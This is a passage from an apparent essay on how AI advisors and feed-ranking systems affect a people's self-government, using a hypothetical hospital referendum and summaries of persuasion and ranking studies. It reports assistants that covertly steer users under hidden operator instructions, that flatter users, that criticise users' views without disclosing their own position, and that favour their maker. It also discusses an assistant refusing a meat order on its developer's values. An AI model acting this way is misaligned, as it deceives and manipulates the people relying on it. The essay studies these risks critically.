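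Outsiders often misjudge what would help. Khader cites Uma Narayan's account of women who wear veils partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors because the women's veiling marks them as pure. An outsider who closed the shrine to free the women would take away their income.

Applied to peoples, the relational autonomy test resembles an old justification for empire, the claim that some peoples are not yet fit to govern themselves. An AI company might reason that a country with a censored press isn't really self-determining, so steering its votes takes nothing away from it.

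If we use the test only to judge the influence, it doesn't support that reasoning. When an assistant damages a country's public debate, the country has a complaint against the operator, but nobody else gains a right to override the country's decisions. Laitinen and Sahlgren also answer the claim that a censored people has no autonomy to lose. They argue that if only people who were already autonomous had a right to respect for their autonomy, those whom discrimination had kept from becoming autonomous could not complain, so they base the right on people's capacities, including undeveloped ones. A censored people likewise has a claim against outsiders who would make it harder for it to start deciding for itself.

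Dropping every substantive condition would avoid paternalism more completely, but the test would then miss the kind of influence that Benson worried about. If an assistant taught city people for decades that rural people are backward, the city people might endorse this belief after careful reflection. A purely procedural test might find nothing wrong, while asking whether rural people can speak and be heard would at least raise the problem. The best version of the test therefore restricts the conditions under which a people forms its aims and leaves the aims to the people. It allows a country to close its rural hospitals, or to adopt religious laws that most outsiders dislike, if its members could argue about the decision and can reopen it. What outsiders may do when a people silences its own minority is a separate question.

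### Where the two tests disagree

Young uses "relational autonomy" and "non-domination" as names for the same ideal. As tests, the two often rule out the same things. For example, an operator that writes its instructions alone and answers to nobody fails both. But an arrangement can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency secretly gains the ability to rewrite the assistant's instructions the night before any vote, but never uses it. For Pettit, the agency dominates voters from the moment it knows what it can do. On a procedural version of relational autonomy, nothing has gone wrong yet, because the agency has not affected anyone's aims or anyone's chance to debate them. Oshana's version would probably support Pettit's verdict, since people who can decide only as long as someone else allows it have little actual power. Pettit seems right, since citizens who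 discovered the agency's access would be justified in demanding its removal.

The two tests disagree in the opposite way about the country with the elected regulator, where the arrangement passes the non-domination test but fails the relational one. Citizens control the power behind the assistant and help set its terms, but they no longer have much of a public debate. They could legally vote to switch the assistant off, but hardly anyone would know how to organize the campaign.

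A republican could reply that the check has decayed too, because voters who no longer argue about politics can't judge whether the regulator is doing its job. This will often be true, and in time the regulator may come to dominate them. But by then the citizens will have lost some of their ability to form and revise their own aims. They could lose it even if no one gained power over them, for example if a hundred small assistants, each too minor to sway a vote, together replaced the town meeting and the local paper. The remedy then would be to pay for reporters and public meetings, since there would be no dominator to restrain.

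## AI advisors: persuasion, shared advice and control over what the advisor values

Voters have always taken advice from others, such as parents, priests, union officials and newspaper columnists, and few people think this makes elections illegitimate. One reason is that these advisors push in different directions. Suppose the six million voters who consult the AI assistant in the referendum example instead consulted 60,000 human advisors, with a hundred clients each. If each advisor switched two clients' votes, and was as likely to push them toward No as toward Yes, the switches would nearly cancel out and leave a net change of a few hundred votes. The assistant also switches two users in every hundred, but all toward Yes, so it moves 120,000 votes.

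Competition among assistants helps only if they lean in different directions. Suppose three assistants have two million users each and each can move 40,000 votes. No would still win unless all three leaned toward Yes. If each assistant's leaning were an independent coin toss, the chance of that would be one in eight. But if all three picked up the same leaning from similar training material, they would have the same effect as one assistant serving all their users.

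A company can also change the advice its chatbot gives to everyone at once. In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, as Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recount in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026, according to Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Most of these people are not asking about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation.

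### How persuasive is AI?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with either a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

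AI was more persuasive than both elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than the control conversation, and AI shifted it by a further 4.6 points. AI also outperformed the canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser had had about 10,000 such conversations at work.

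Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

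This is probably because AI can fit more factual claims into a conversation. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were very poor at noticing when a persuader said something false.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group's. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased it by about 7 pence. These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations.

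An assistant's influence also depends on its underlying model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

All of these participants had agreed to sit through a persuasive message or conversation. Velez and colleagues studied what happens when people don't have to. They built their own assistant, recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it, then randomly divided 3,160 people into groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally.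 Everyone else used the ordinary assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The single open conversation moved this vote 21 percentage points toward the chatbot's side. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it 1 point, with an uncertainty range of −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, covert persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

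Part of the reason is that the covert assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But users whose habits gave the assistant more chances received more than twice as many of its arguments and were no more persuaded by them. A passing remark about basic income in a conversation about household bills is probably also much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

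In the referendum example, about three million of the assistant's users would otherwise vote No, so switching 120,000 of them means persuading one in 25. A covert effect of 1 point would switch only about 30,000, and No would still win. An effect of 3.7 points, the top of the margin of error, would switch 111,000, and Yes would win. Open persuasion would be enough for Yes to win if one in five of these No voters had a single conversation as effective as the one in the experiment. These are rough estimates. Votes in a hard-fought campaign are probably harder to change than views on basic income, but a determined company could train a model to persuade, whereas the researchers only gave theirs a deliberately restrained instruction.

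### Small effects and serious wrongs

The wrongness of influence does not seem to depend on how many minds it changes. The open conversation changed about twenty times as many minds as eight weeks of covert steering, yet the covert steering seems worse. People in the open conversation could see what the chatbot was doing, and they rated it as far more likely to be trying to persuade them than people in an ordinary chat did. They could discount its arguments, look for replies or stop reading. Users of the covert assistant had come for help with something else. They rated it as slightly more biased than the ordinary assistant, but they had no way of knowing what it was arguing for or on whose instructions.

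An operator that runs a covert campaign through its AI advisor wrongs its users even if the campaign fails. They relied on the operator for honest help, and it used that reliance for a purpose they hadn't agreed to. Similarly, a postman who secretly throws away one party's leaflets wrongs the people on his route even if none of them would have read the leaflets.

The size of an effect still matters for how urgently a society should respond. Being open about trying to persuade people also doesn't excuse every method. A chatbot that openly argues for Yes with many false claims misrepresents the options, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. They also point out that a company can give one side an advantage without deceiving anyone, by deciding which positions its models will argue for. If both campaigns use the same assistant and it writes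 leaflets only for Yes, the company has given only the Yes campaign a skilled advocate.

### Do different assistants lean the same way?

An assistant can steer people covertly without any secret instruction. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, on topics from student debt to wedding etiquette. They made each model pick a side, which they counted as its position. Then, in a fresh conversation, they asked for help thinking the question through and mentioned which way they were leaning.

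The models' replies one-sidedly criticized the user's side 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's position, compared with 16% when the user leaned the same way. Of these critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model had a position of its own. A standard industry test of political balance would miss this because it checks whether a model can argue either side on request, which all six models could do almost perfectly.

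On public policy, though, three of the models mostly backed the user's existing view, Grok pushed its own position, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer usually declined to give a verdict. The positions also differed between companies. Pradhan and colleagues worry that a model will gradually draw its regular users toward its own opinions, but this is an inference, since they did not measure anyone's opinions over time. For the three models that backed users' views, the more likely danger is that people become more confident in the opinions they already hold.

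A model's leanings can also affect answers that look purely factual. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude models gave a lower probability when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, Claude's maker, than when the investment was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias toward their maker. Many of the biases in the study were small and some of the tasks were artificial, but an assistant that advises voters on whether to regulate AI companies would have a serious flaw if it favored its maker.

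Some evidence suggests that models resemble one another more than people do. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that when models and human readers marked a text, the models agreed with each other several times more than with the readers. The task has little to do with politics, but the result suggests that consulting a second AI may add less variety than consulting a second person.

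### Does shared advice make people more alike?

Conlon and Schwardmann tested how AI advice affects decisions, using 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and which public policies to support. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Its advice still brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The researchers also described the experiment to 249 experts, and 82% predicted that the advice would push these people further apart. Even a version that flattered users much more didn't leave them further apart than people who had no AI to talk to.

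People lose nothing when they converge because they have learned something, and the AI's advice made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on problems with a correct answer. But decisions converged about as much on questions of preference, which have no correct answer. Participants may have discovered considerations they cared about, or they may have adopted the model's preferences. Decisions converged more when the AI stated more facts, which suggests that the first explanation is at least partly right.

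Two other studies give weaker evidence and point in different directions. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) examined advice that people wrote about dilemmas after discussing them with an AI. They borrowed from their own AI's messages, but people who had used the same company's model did not write detectably similar advice, since each had had a different conversation. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a neutral assistant pulled extreme opinions toward the middle in a group of simulated people. If real groups behave this way, the effect might calm some bitter disputes, but it might also have slowed the abolition of slavery, which was once an extreme opinion.

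These studies show that shared advice can narrow differences between people even when the advisor flatters each of them, but none shows that AI has made a whole society's political views more uniform.

### When people let the AI decide

A people could lose some of its ability to form its own aims if its members stopped working out their opinions for themselves, even if they still disagreed with one another. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate each conversation for its potential to give the user false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or take over decisions that express the user's values.

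Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort the user's beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. In some of the clearest cases, users had the AI write every message to a romantic partner and sent the messages nearly word for word. A few later expressed regret, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

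These figures mostly measure potential. The researchers found signs that a user had acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user regretted their actions in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the chat to say so. Deferring to an AI also isn't always a loss. People give up nothing important by letting it fill in a tax form, but they may if they let it decide what a fair tax would be.

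Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to conversations in general. A company that trains its models on user approval may be training them to take over more of people's judgment. But the ratings could also mean that many people want to hand over some decisions, and a company that refused to let them would overrule their choice about how to use their time.

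AI advisors may affect self-government more by discouraging people from consulting one another than by persuading them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Canfer Akbulut and colleagues had people discuss their personal relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Participants became more likely to follow its advice over the five days. In two of the three groups, they also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The third group's comfort with friends and experts didn't decline, so the effect may depend on how the assistant is designed. We can't infer the effects of ten years of political advice from five days of personal advice. But public debate consists largely of people asking one another what they think, and an assistant could weaken this habit even if it didn't change anyone's vote.

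### Can an AI's values coerce the people who use it?

Suppose your shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. You disagree, and you had no say in the assistant's values. One argument for democratic control of alignment is that the developer is coercing you. The developer never deals with you in person, but coercion can be indirect, as when an abusive partner limits what someone can do with a bank account.

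Steingrüber and Baum think this is the most promising argument that democratic control matters apart from its results. They point out that it needs four claims:

1. A developer really can coerce users through an AI's values.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Experts who chose the values could neither prevent the coercion nor justify it in some other way.

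Whether the assistant coerces you by refusing to order meat depends on your alternatives. If you can switch to another assistant or walk to the butcher, you are no worse off than a customer of a vegan supermarket, who can shop elsewhere. But if nearly all shops took orders only through this assistant, its refusal would make buying meat impossible, or at least very difficult.

Defenders of the argument usually say the coercion is unjustified because nobody knows for certain which values are correct. This uncertainty makes it harder to explain their confidence that coercion is wrong, although one can reasonably be surer about coercion than about meat. Experts might also try to justify their choice with a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. One such rule weights the value each moral view gives an action by the probability that the view is right. Suppose the experts give 60% to a view on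 which eating meat is harmless and 40% to a view on which it is seriously wrong. On the first view, refusing the order does 1 unit of harm by inconveniencing the user. On the second, filling it does 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 4 units for filling the order and only 0.6 for refusing it, so the assistant should refuse, even though the experts think eating meat is probably harmless. A user who eats meat may not find this a convincing reason to let someone else decide.

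Democratic procedures require somebody to decide who votes and on what, and people affected by the result could reasonably reject those rules too. If the procedure includes only principles that everyone accepts, it may leave most of the assistant's behavior undecided.

The most damaging objection is that experts could prevent the coercion without any vote, by ensuring that people can always choose among assistants with different values. Steingrüber and Baum therefore favor combining expert judgment with public participation, with safeguards against monopolies and against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned. For example, if every company trained its shopping assistant to refuse to buy meat, switching assistants would not help someone who wanted it.

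When an assistant leaves out the best argument against a ballot measure, misrepresentation, in Pettit's sense, describes the omission better than coercion does. Coercion seems to be the wrong complaint about political advice in most cases. You know when an assistant refuses to buy meat, but you may never know that it left out an argument, so you have no reason to look for another assistant. Having a choice of assistants also doesn't help voters who don't use one.

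### Better results or a say in the decision?

Other arguments for public control appeal to its results. People may know their own interests better than experts do, and experts may be biased toward people like themselves. A large group may also judge better than a small one. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 98% of the time.

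Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters seldom meet the theorem's conditions, and a shared advisor makes matters worse. If all 101 voters follow one assistant that is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time. The public might therefore judge an assistant's values well only if people hadn't already taken their opinions of those values from the assistant. Experts could also use the theorem by voting among themselves.

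Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, object to justifying public control of AI by its results, because the public would then have no claim to be involved if a company's staff could produce equally good results alone. They prefer relational reasons, which concern how people with power treat those who must live with their decisions. Psychologists have found that people want to be heard and want decision-makers to take their needs seriously, even when the decision goes against them. In one experiment the paper describes, explaining how an algorithm divided goods did not make people think it was fairer, but letting groups discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

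This evidence is about what people perceive as fair, and a company could make its users feel heard while ignoring everything they said. Wielinga and Buijsman therefore also rely on Young's view that people who set the conditions of others' actions dominate them unless those others have control in return. On this view, a company that shapes what millions of people know owes them real influence over how it does so. Representatives of the groups most at risk would need to take part, and decision-makers would have to give their views due weight.

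The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects that citizens already elect legislatures that can regulate AI, and that extra participation takes time and money that the worst-off people don't have. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that laws leave many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, doesn't amount to a democratic decision that companies may replace their translators with AI. They would pay participants and have them consider whether and how to use a system, rather than help the company improve its product.

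The reply is persuasive for political advice, since an electoral law could ban false statements about a ballot measure and still let the operator choose which true statements users see first. But if the public controlled that choice, a governing majority might vote for an assistant that favored its own side. It would be safer for the public to set rules that protect whichever side is losing, such as a right for both campaigns to see and reply to the assistant's arguments, and to leave the assistant's answers open to dispute.

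### Open advice, covert steering and a shared default

The three tests can now be applied to three ways in which the assistant might move voters toward closing small rural hospitals.

**Open advice.** A voter asks an AI assistant how to vote. The assistant recommends Yes, explains why, discloses that its maker also supports Yes, and gives the best case for No. On the welfare test, whether this is acceptable depends on whether the recommendation is good, and a bad one could do great harm because open persuasion works so well. Accurate and fairly presented advice doesn't interfere with anyone, but the operator may still fail the non-domination test if nobody could stop it from switching to misleading advice. Under the relational autonomy test, even a 21-point swing is compatible with self-government if No campaigners can see the assistant's arguments and answer them in time.

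**Covert steering.** The operator tells the assistant to slip in arguments for Yes whenever a user mentions health or taxes. This passes the welfare test if Yes is better for people and the benefit outweighs the loss of trust when users find out. By that test, the main problem with a 1-point effect would be its small size. The steering fails the non-domination test even if it changes no votes, because the operator misrepresents what its users are getting and they cannot control it. Velez and colleagues suggest a partial check. Covert persuasion has to appear in the assistant's answers, so independent auditors could send it the same questions every week and look for changes. This would limit the operator's power only if someone could then force the operator to stop.

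The result of the relational autonomy test is less obvious here, because a failed campaign does little damage to public debate. The steering still fails the test, mainly because the operator set the terms alone and in secret. Without a condition against this, the test would allow manipulation that didn't work.

**A shared default.** The assistant leans toward Yes because of its training, though nobody told it to, and six million people use it because it came with their phones. This may well pass the welfare test, since AI advice can make people's decisions more accurate, although everyone who uses the assistant would share its mistakes. As for domination, a company that has never measured how persuasive its assistant is can hardly claim not to know its power, since the results of experiments on the leading models are public.

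Under the relational autonomy test, the most distinctive worry about the shared default is that voters will consult one another less and few will meet an argument the assistant tends to leave out. Disclosure could help a little. Pradhan and colleagues could often tell from the internal activity of the three open-weight models they studied whether a model was about to disagree with the user, so developers could plausibly train models to say when their own position is affecting their advice. Claude Sonnet 5 already did so in about four in ten of its critical replies. But a user who knows that the assistant leans toward Yes still hasn't heard from the rural doctor who would have argued for No. Phone makers could spread voters across several advisors by offering a choice of assistants when people set up a new phone, but more voters would hear the doctor's argument only if those assistants had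 different leanings.

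## Recommender systems: who decides what a society pays attention to?

A rural doctor can also post an argument for No on a social media site. How many voters see it depends on the site's recommender system, the software that chooses which posts to show each person and in what order. An AI advisor influences people mostly through what it tells them, but a recommender system can influence them without making any argument, by giving some posts a large audience and others almost none.

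### How a feed ranks posts

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four stages in a recommender system. Moderation removes posts that break the site's rules. Candidate generation narrows what may be millions of posts to about 500 that might interest a particular user. Ranking scores each one, and re-ranking adjusts the order, for example so that one author doesn't fill the top of the feed.

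The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a useful example because it published the weights that its ranker uses in August 2026, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's guide to the code, explains what happens when someone opens X's main feed, called For You. The system collects a few thousand posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model makes about sixty predictions about this person, such as how likely they are to like the post, reply to it or report it. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

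score = (w₁ × P₁) + (w₂ × P₂) + … + (wₙ × Pₙ)

If P₁ is the probability of a like, w₁ is the weight X gives to likes. In the August code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Reactions that suggest the reader dislikes the post have negative weights. The weight for a report was −234. The formula applies this weight to the probability that this particular reader will report the post, not to the number of reports the post has already received, so some users were wrong to claim that one report cancels 468 likes.

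The system then adjusts some scores (a stranger's post loses a quarter of its score, for instance), sorts the posts, selects 50 and shows 35.

A reader might see two posts about the measure to close small rural hospitals. In one, the doctor explains that patients in small hospitals die more often because they are older. The other mocks rural people for being sentimental about their hospitals. This reader is much more likely to like the doctor's post but more likely to reply to the mocking one. The table leaves out all other reactions to keep the sums short.

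| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's explanation | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 |
| Mockery | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17 | 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.11 |

The mockery comes first when the reply weight is 5, but an engineer can put the doctor's explanation first by lowering the weight to 3. The order flips at exactly 4, without any change in the posts or the reader's opinions.

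Companies do change these numbers. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research center at New York University, discusses a file released with the site's code in 2023. Taken at face value, the file gave a reply 54 times the weight of a like, compared with ten times in August 2026. X changed the weight for "not interested" four times between August and December 2026, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on each release of the code by a user named Mick.

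If six million people each see 35 posts a day, changing the recommender's weights so that just one post in each person's feed is different redirects six million views a day. Posts about crime might replace posts about hospitals, and the country would then hear less about hospitals, even if nobody had changed their mind about them. Campaigns and newspapers would also notice which subjects people still read about and write more about those, so the change would reach people who never open the feed.

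### Field experiments

Most experiments on feeds have tested whether they change political attitudes, a narrower question than whether they direct attention. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. Related studies on Facebook removed reshared posts or showed people less from like-minded sources. The results, published in 2023, showed no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, even though the chronological feed changed what people saw and led them to use the sites less.

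For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed beforehand. In that group, switching to the algorithmic feed made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. It didn't detectably change which party they identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other one. For people who already used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

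The asymmetry probably comes from whom people follow. The algorithmic feed showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organizations 58% less often. People new to the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists and could keep seeing their posts after switching back. By the end, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. An experiment that turns an algorithm off may therefore find no change because the algorithm has already had its effect. But only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and people who choose that setting may react differently from those who keep the default.

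Other researchers have changed the ranking themselves. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. After three days, a browser extension began moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and up others'. People who saw fewer of these posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they were reading, though this didn't seem to last.

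In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest and longest of these experiments. For six months around the 2024 US election, they tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X. One ranker promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and demoted insults and moral outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

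On average, the rankers reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations, and only those two had a statistically significant effect individually. People didn't become better informed or happier, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the sites. They spent a little less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a company doesn't always lose its audience when it makes its feed less hostile.

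### What small effects leave open

These results are good evidence against the idea that whoever runs a feed can make a country believe anything. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, seeing about 90% fewer hostile posts for a week moved people by only two degrees. On the welfare test, such a small effect per person is a modest benefit, though it could add up across a population.

But an experiment of this kind changes the feeds of only a few thousand people and compares them with others who live in the same country, read the same newspapers and hear the same politicians. If a local paper has stopped covering rural hospitals because the ranker no longer sends readers to those stories, people with chronological feeds lose the coverage too, and the comparison will miss the loss. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure the effect of changing the ranking for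 everyone on a platform. They expect that effect to be larger, partly because journalists and politicians might start writing more constructive posts to reach an audience.

These experiments tested rankings that companies had designed for business reasons or that researchers had designed to study polarization. None tested the weights an operator would choose if it wanted to win a referendum. The non-domination test depends on what an operator could do and whether anyone could stop it, so a small effect from the operator's current weights is weak evidence that it lacks power.

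A feed can also change public debate a great deal without changing opinions. When news organizations' posts appear less than half as often, people have fewer facts in common to argue about, whether or not they move left or right. If few people in a country have heard about the hospital measure before voting on it, a survey of attitudes may not detect the problem. Under the relational autonomy test, this lack of shared information counts as damage to a people's ability to deliberate.

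### Do feeds dominate people?

In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that algorithms threaten republican freedom because feeds and targeted advertising dominate people both as individuals and as citizens. Maas makes a similar argument about AI in public services.

Individuals adapt their behavior to algorithms they can't control. Hamilton's example is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices won't spoil the surprise. This is a weak case, since a spoiled surprise hardly threatens anyone's basic liberties. A company's power to shape what people think by promoting some posts and hiding others is more serious. Hamilton borrows an image from Pettit, in which people are free only if their doors are open and nobody could shut, jam or hide one with impunity. Hiding a door is a good description of what the ranker can do. If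 the doctor's post is 400th in everyone's feed, the doctor is still free to publish and voters are still free to search for the post, but voters don't know it exists.

However, every ranking puts something 400th, so a low position alone can't count as interference in Pettit's sense. The operator would clearly interfere if it buried posts by the No campaign while telling users that the feed simply showed what interested them, because that would misrepresent their options. An operator that could do this without anyone stopping it would dominate its users even if it never did so.

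Citizens are subject to political decisions that foreign companies make. Hamilton describes how Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred and genocide against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the company had to decide whether to block the posts. Before an important election in Turkey, X's owner, Elon Musk, complied with the Turkish leadership's demands to censor some content. Hamilton concludes that national governments can't hold multinational companies to account, partly because the companies change their products faster than governments can regulate them. But the Turkish case doesn't fit this conclusion very well, because X did comply with a national government. The problem there was that the government was using X against its own voters.

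Hamilton gives two answers to the objection that nobody has to use a feed. One is that people would lose too much by leaving. Google, for example, collects data through email and document storage, so avoiding advertising based on that data would mean nearly disconnecting from the internet. This may be right about data collection, but it doesn't show that people can't give up a social media feed, and many manage without one. A local reporter or a candidate whose audience is there would lose much more by leaving.

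Hamilton's other answer is stronger. People who leave still have to live under the politicians and laws chosen by those who stay. The doctor can delete every account, and the hospital will still close if Yes wins. The four million voters who never consulted the AI assistant have the same complaint.

Defenders of the companies could say that users collectively restrain a site because it fears losing them, and money, if it ranks posts badly. That may be true of changes that everyone hates, but people can leave over a change only if they know something has changed. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74% of participants, including those in the control groups, noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. Leaving also comes too late to undo some effects, as the people who switched to a chronological feed in the study by Gauthier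 and colleagues illustrate.

Hamilton accepts that newspapers and television have long held similar power. But everyone who buys a newspaper sees the same front page, so a rival editor can point out what is missing. With six million personalized feeds, only the operator can easily see what the country as a whole is reading.

### Can a feed help people understand themselves?

Brown argues that feeds often work against what people want on reflection, because they learn mainly from behavior. Someone who watches a video for twelve seconds might be enjoying it, hating it or talking to their spouse. Many people would like to use their phones less. In an experiment that Brown cites, 78% of participants chose to set binding limits on their screen time and were still using those limits in the final weeks. Even an accurate prediction of what will hold someone's attention can be a bad guide to what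 that person would choose.

But Brown also thinks recommendations can help people discover what they want. The BBC journalist Ellie House realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and a playlist described as "sapphic". The recommendations prompted her to question her sexuality, but she worked out the answer herself.

Recommender systems can also mislead users. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she has been behaving like a conservative, and distances herself from her relatives. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslims. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices. An explanation such as "users like you enjoyed this" wouldn't be enough, because Farah needs to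 know whether "like you" refers to her behavior or her address.

Brown's argument is about individuals, but a people can learn about itself in a similar way. Patients in different villages may each think their long ambulance journey was bad luck, until a feed shows them hundreds of similar stories and they start a campaign. A chronological feed of posts from friends might never have brought them together. Anyone who defends self-determination should count this in favor of recommender systems, since people can't pursue an aim together until they know they share it.

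A whole society can also make Farah's mistake. If a feed shows more posts from activists and fewer news reports, readers who treat it as a sample of their fellow citizens may conclude that the country is more extreme than it is. They may then vote against views that very few people hold.

### Remedies

Publishing the weights is a start because it lets outsiders notice changes, but how much it helps depends on what the company includes. Early in 2026, before X released its weights, Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that researchers found the published code of little use for understanding the site. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Even a full and accurate release would only tell people what X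 had decided, and wouldn't let them stop X from raising the reply weight the night before a vote.

User controls go further, because a "not interested" button, a survey about what people want to see, or a chronological setting gives each person some power over their own feed. A ranker doesn't dominate people if they can overrule it whenever they like. The controls should also improve welfare for those who use them, but many people don't. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, 76% of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default. People's complaint as citizens is that they have no control over what other voters see, and controls over their own feeds don't change that.

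The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has proposed "middleware", which would let people choose who ranks their feed. As Brown explains, a user could replace the site's own ranker with one from, say, a group of universities that vouched for its sources. This would make power less concentrated. If six million people were spread evenly over ten independent rankers, no ranker could redirect the attention of more than 600,000. But the site would still hold the posts, so the law would have to stop it from cutting off rankers it disliked. Most people might also stay with the default.

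Middleware does worse on the relational autonomy test if Yes and No voters each choose rankers that hide the other side's campaign. A modest rule could limit this, such as requiring every ranker to show some posts from both campaigns in the weeks before a referendum.

Alternatively, a site could keep one ranker and give it better aims, but somebody has to choose them. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, expert judges helped select the rankers, and one of the two that significantly reduced hostility did so partly by demoting moral outrage. Such a ranker might pass the welfare test, but along with insults it could demote a post by a patient who has good reason to be outraged that the local hospital will close. Another ranker favored political posts that an AI expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, and a small minority's problem might interest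 neither of them.

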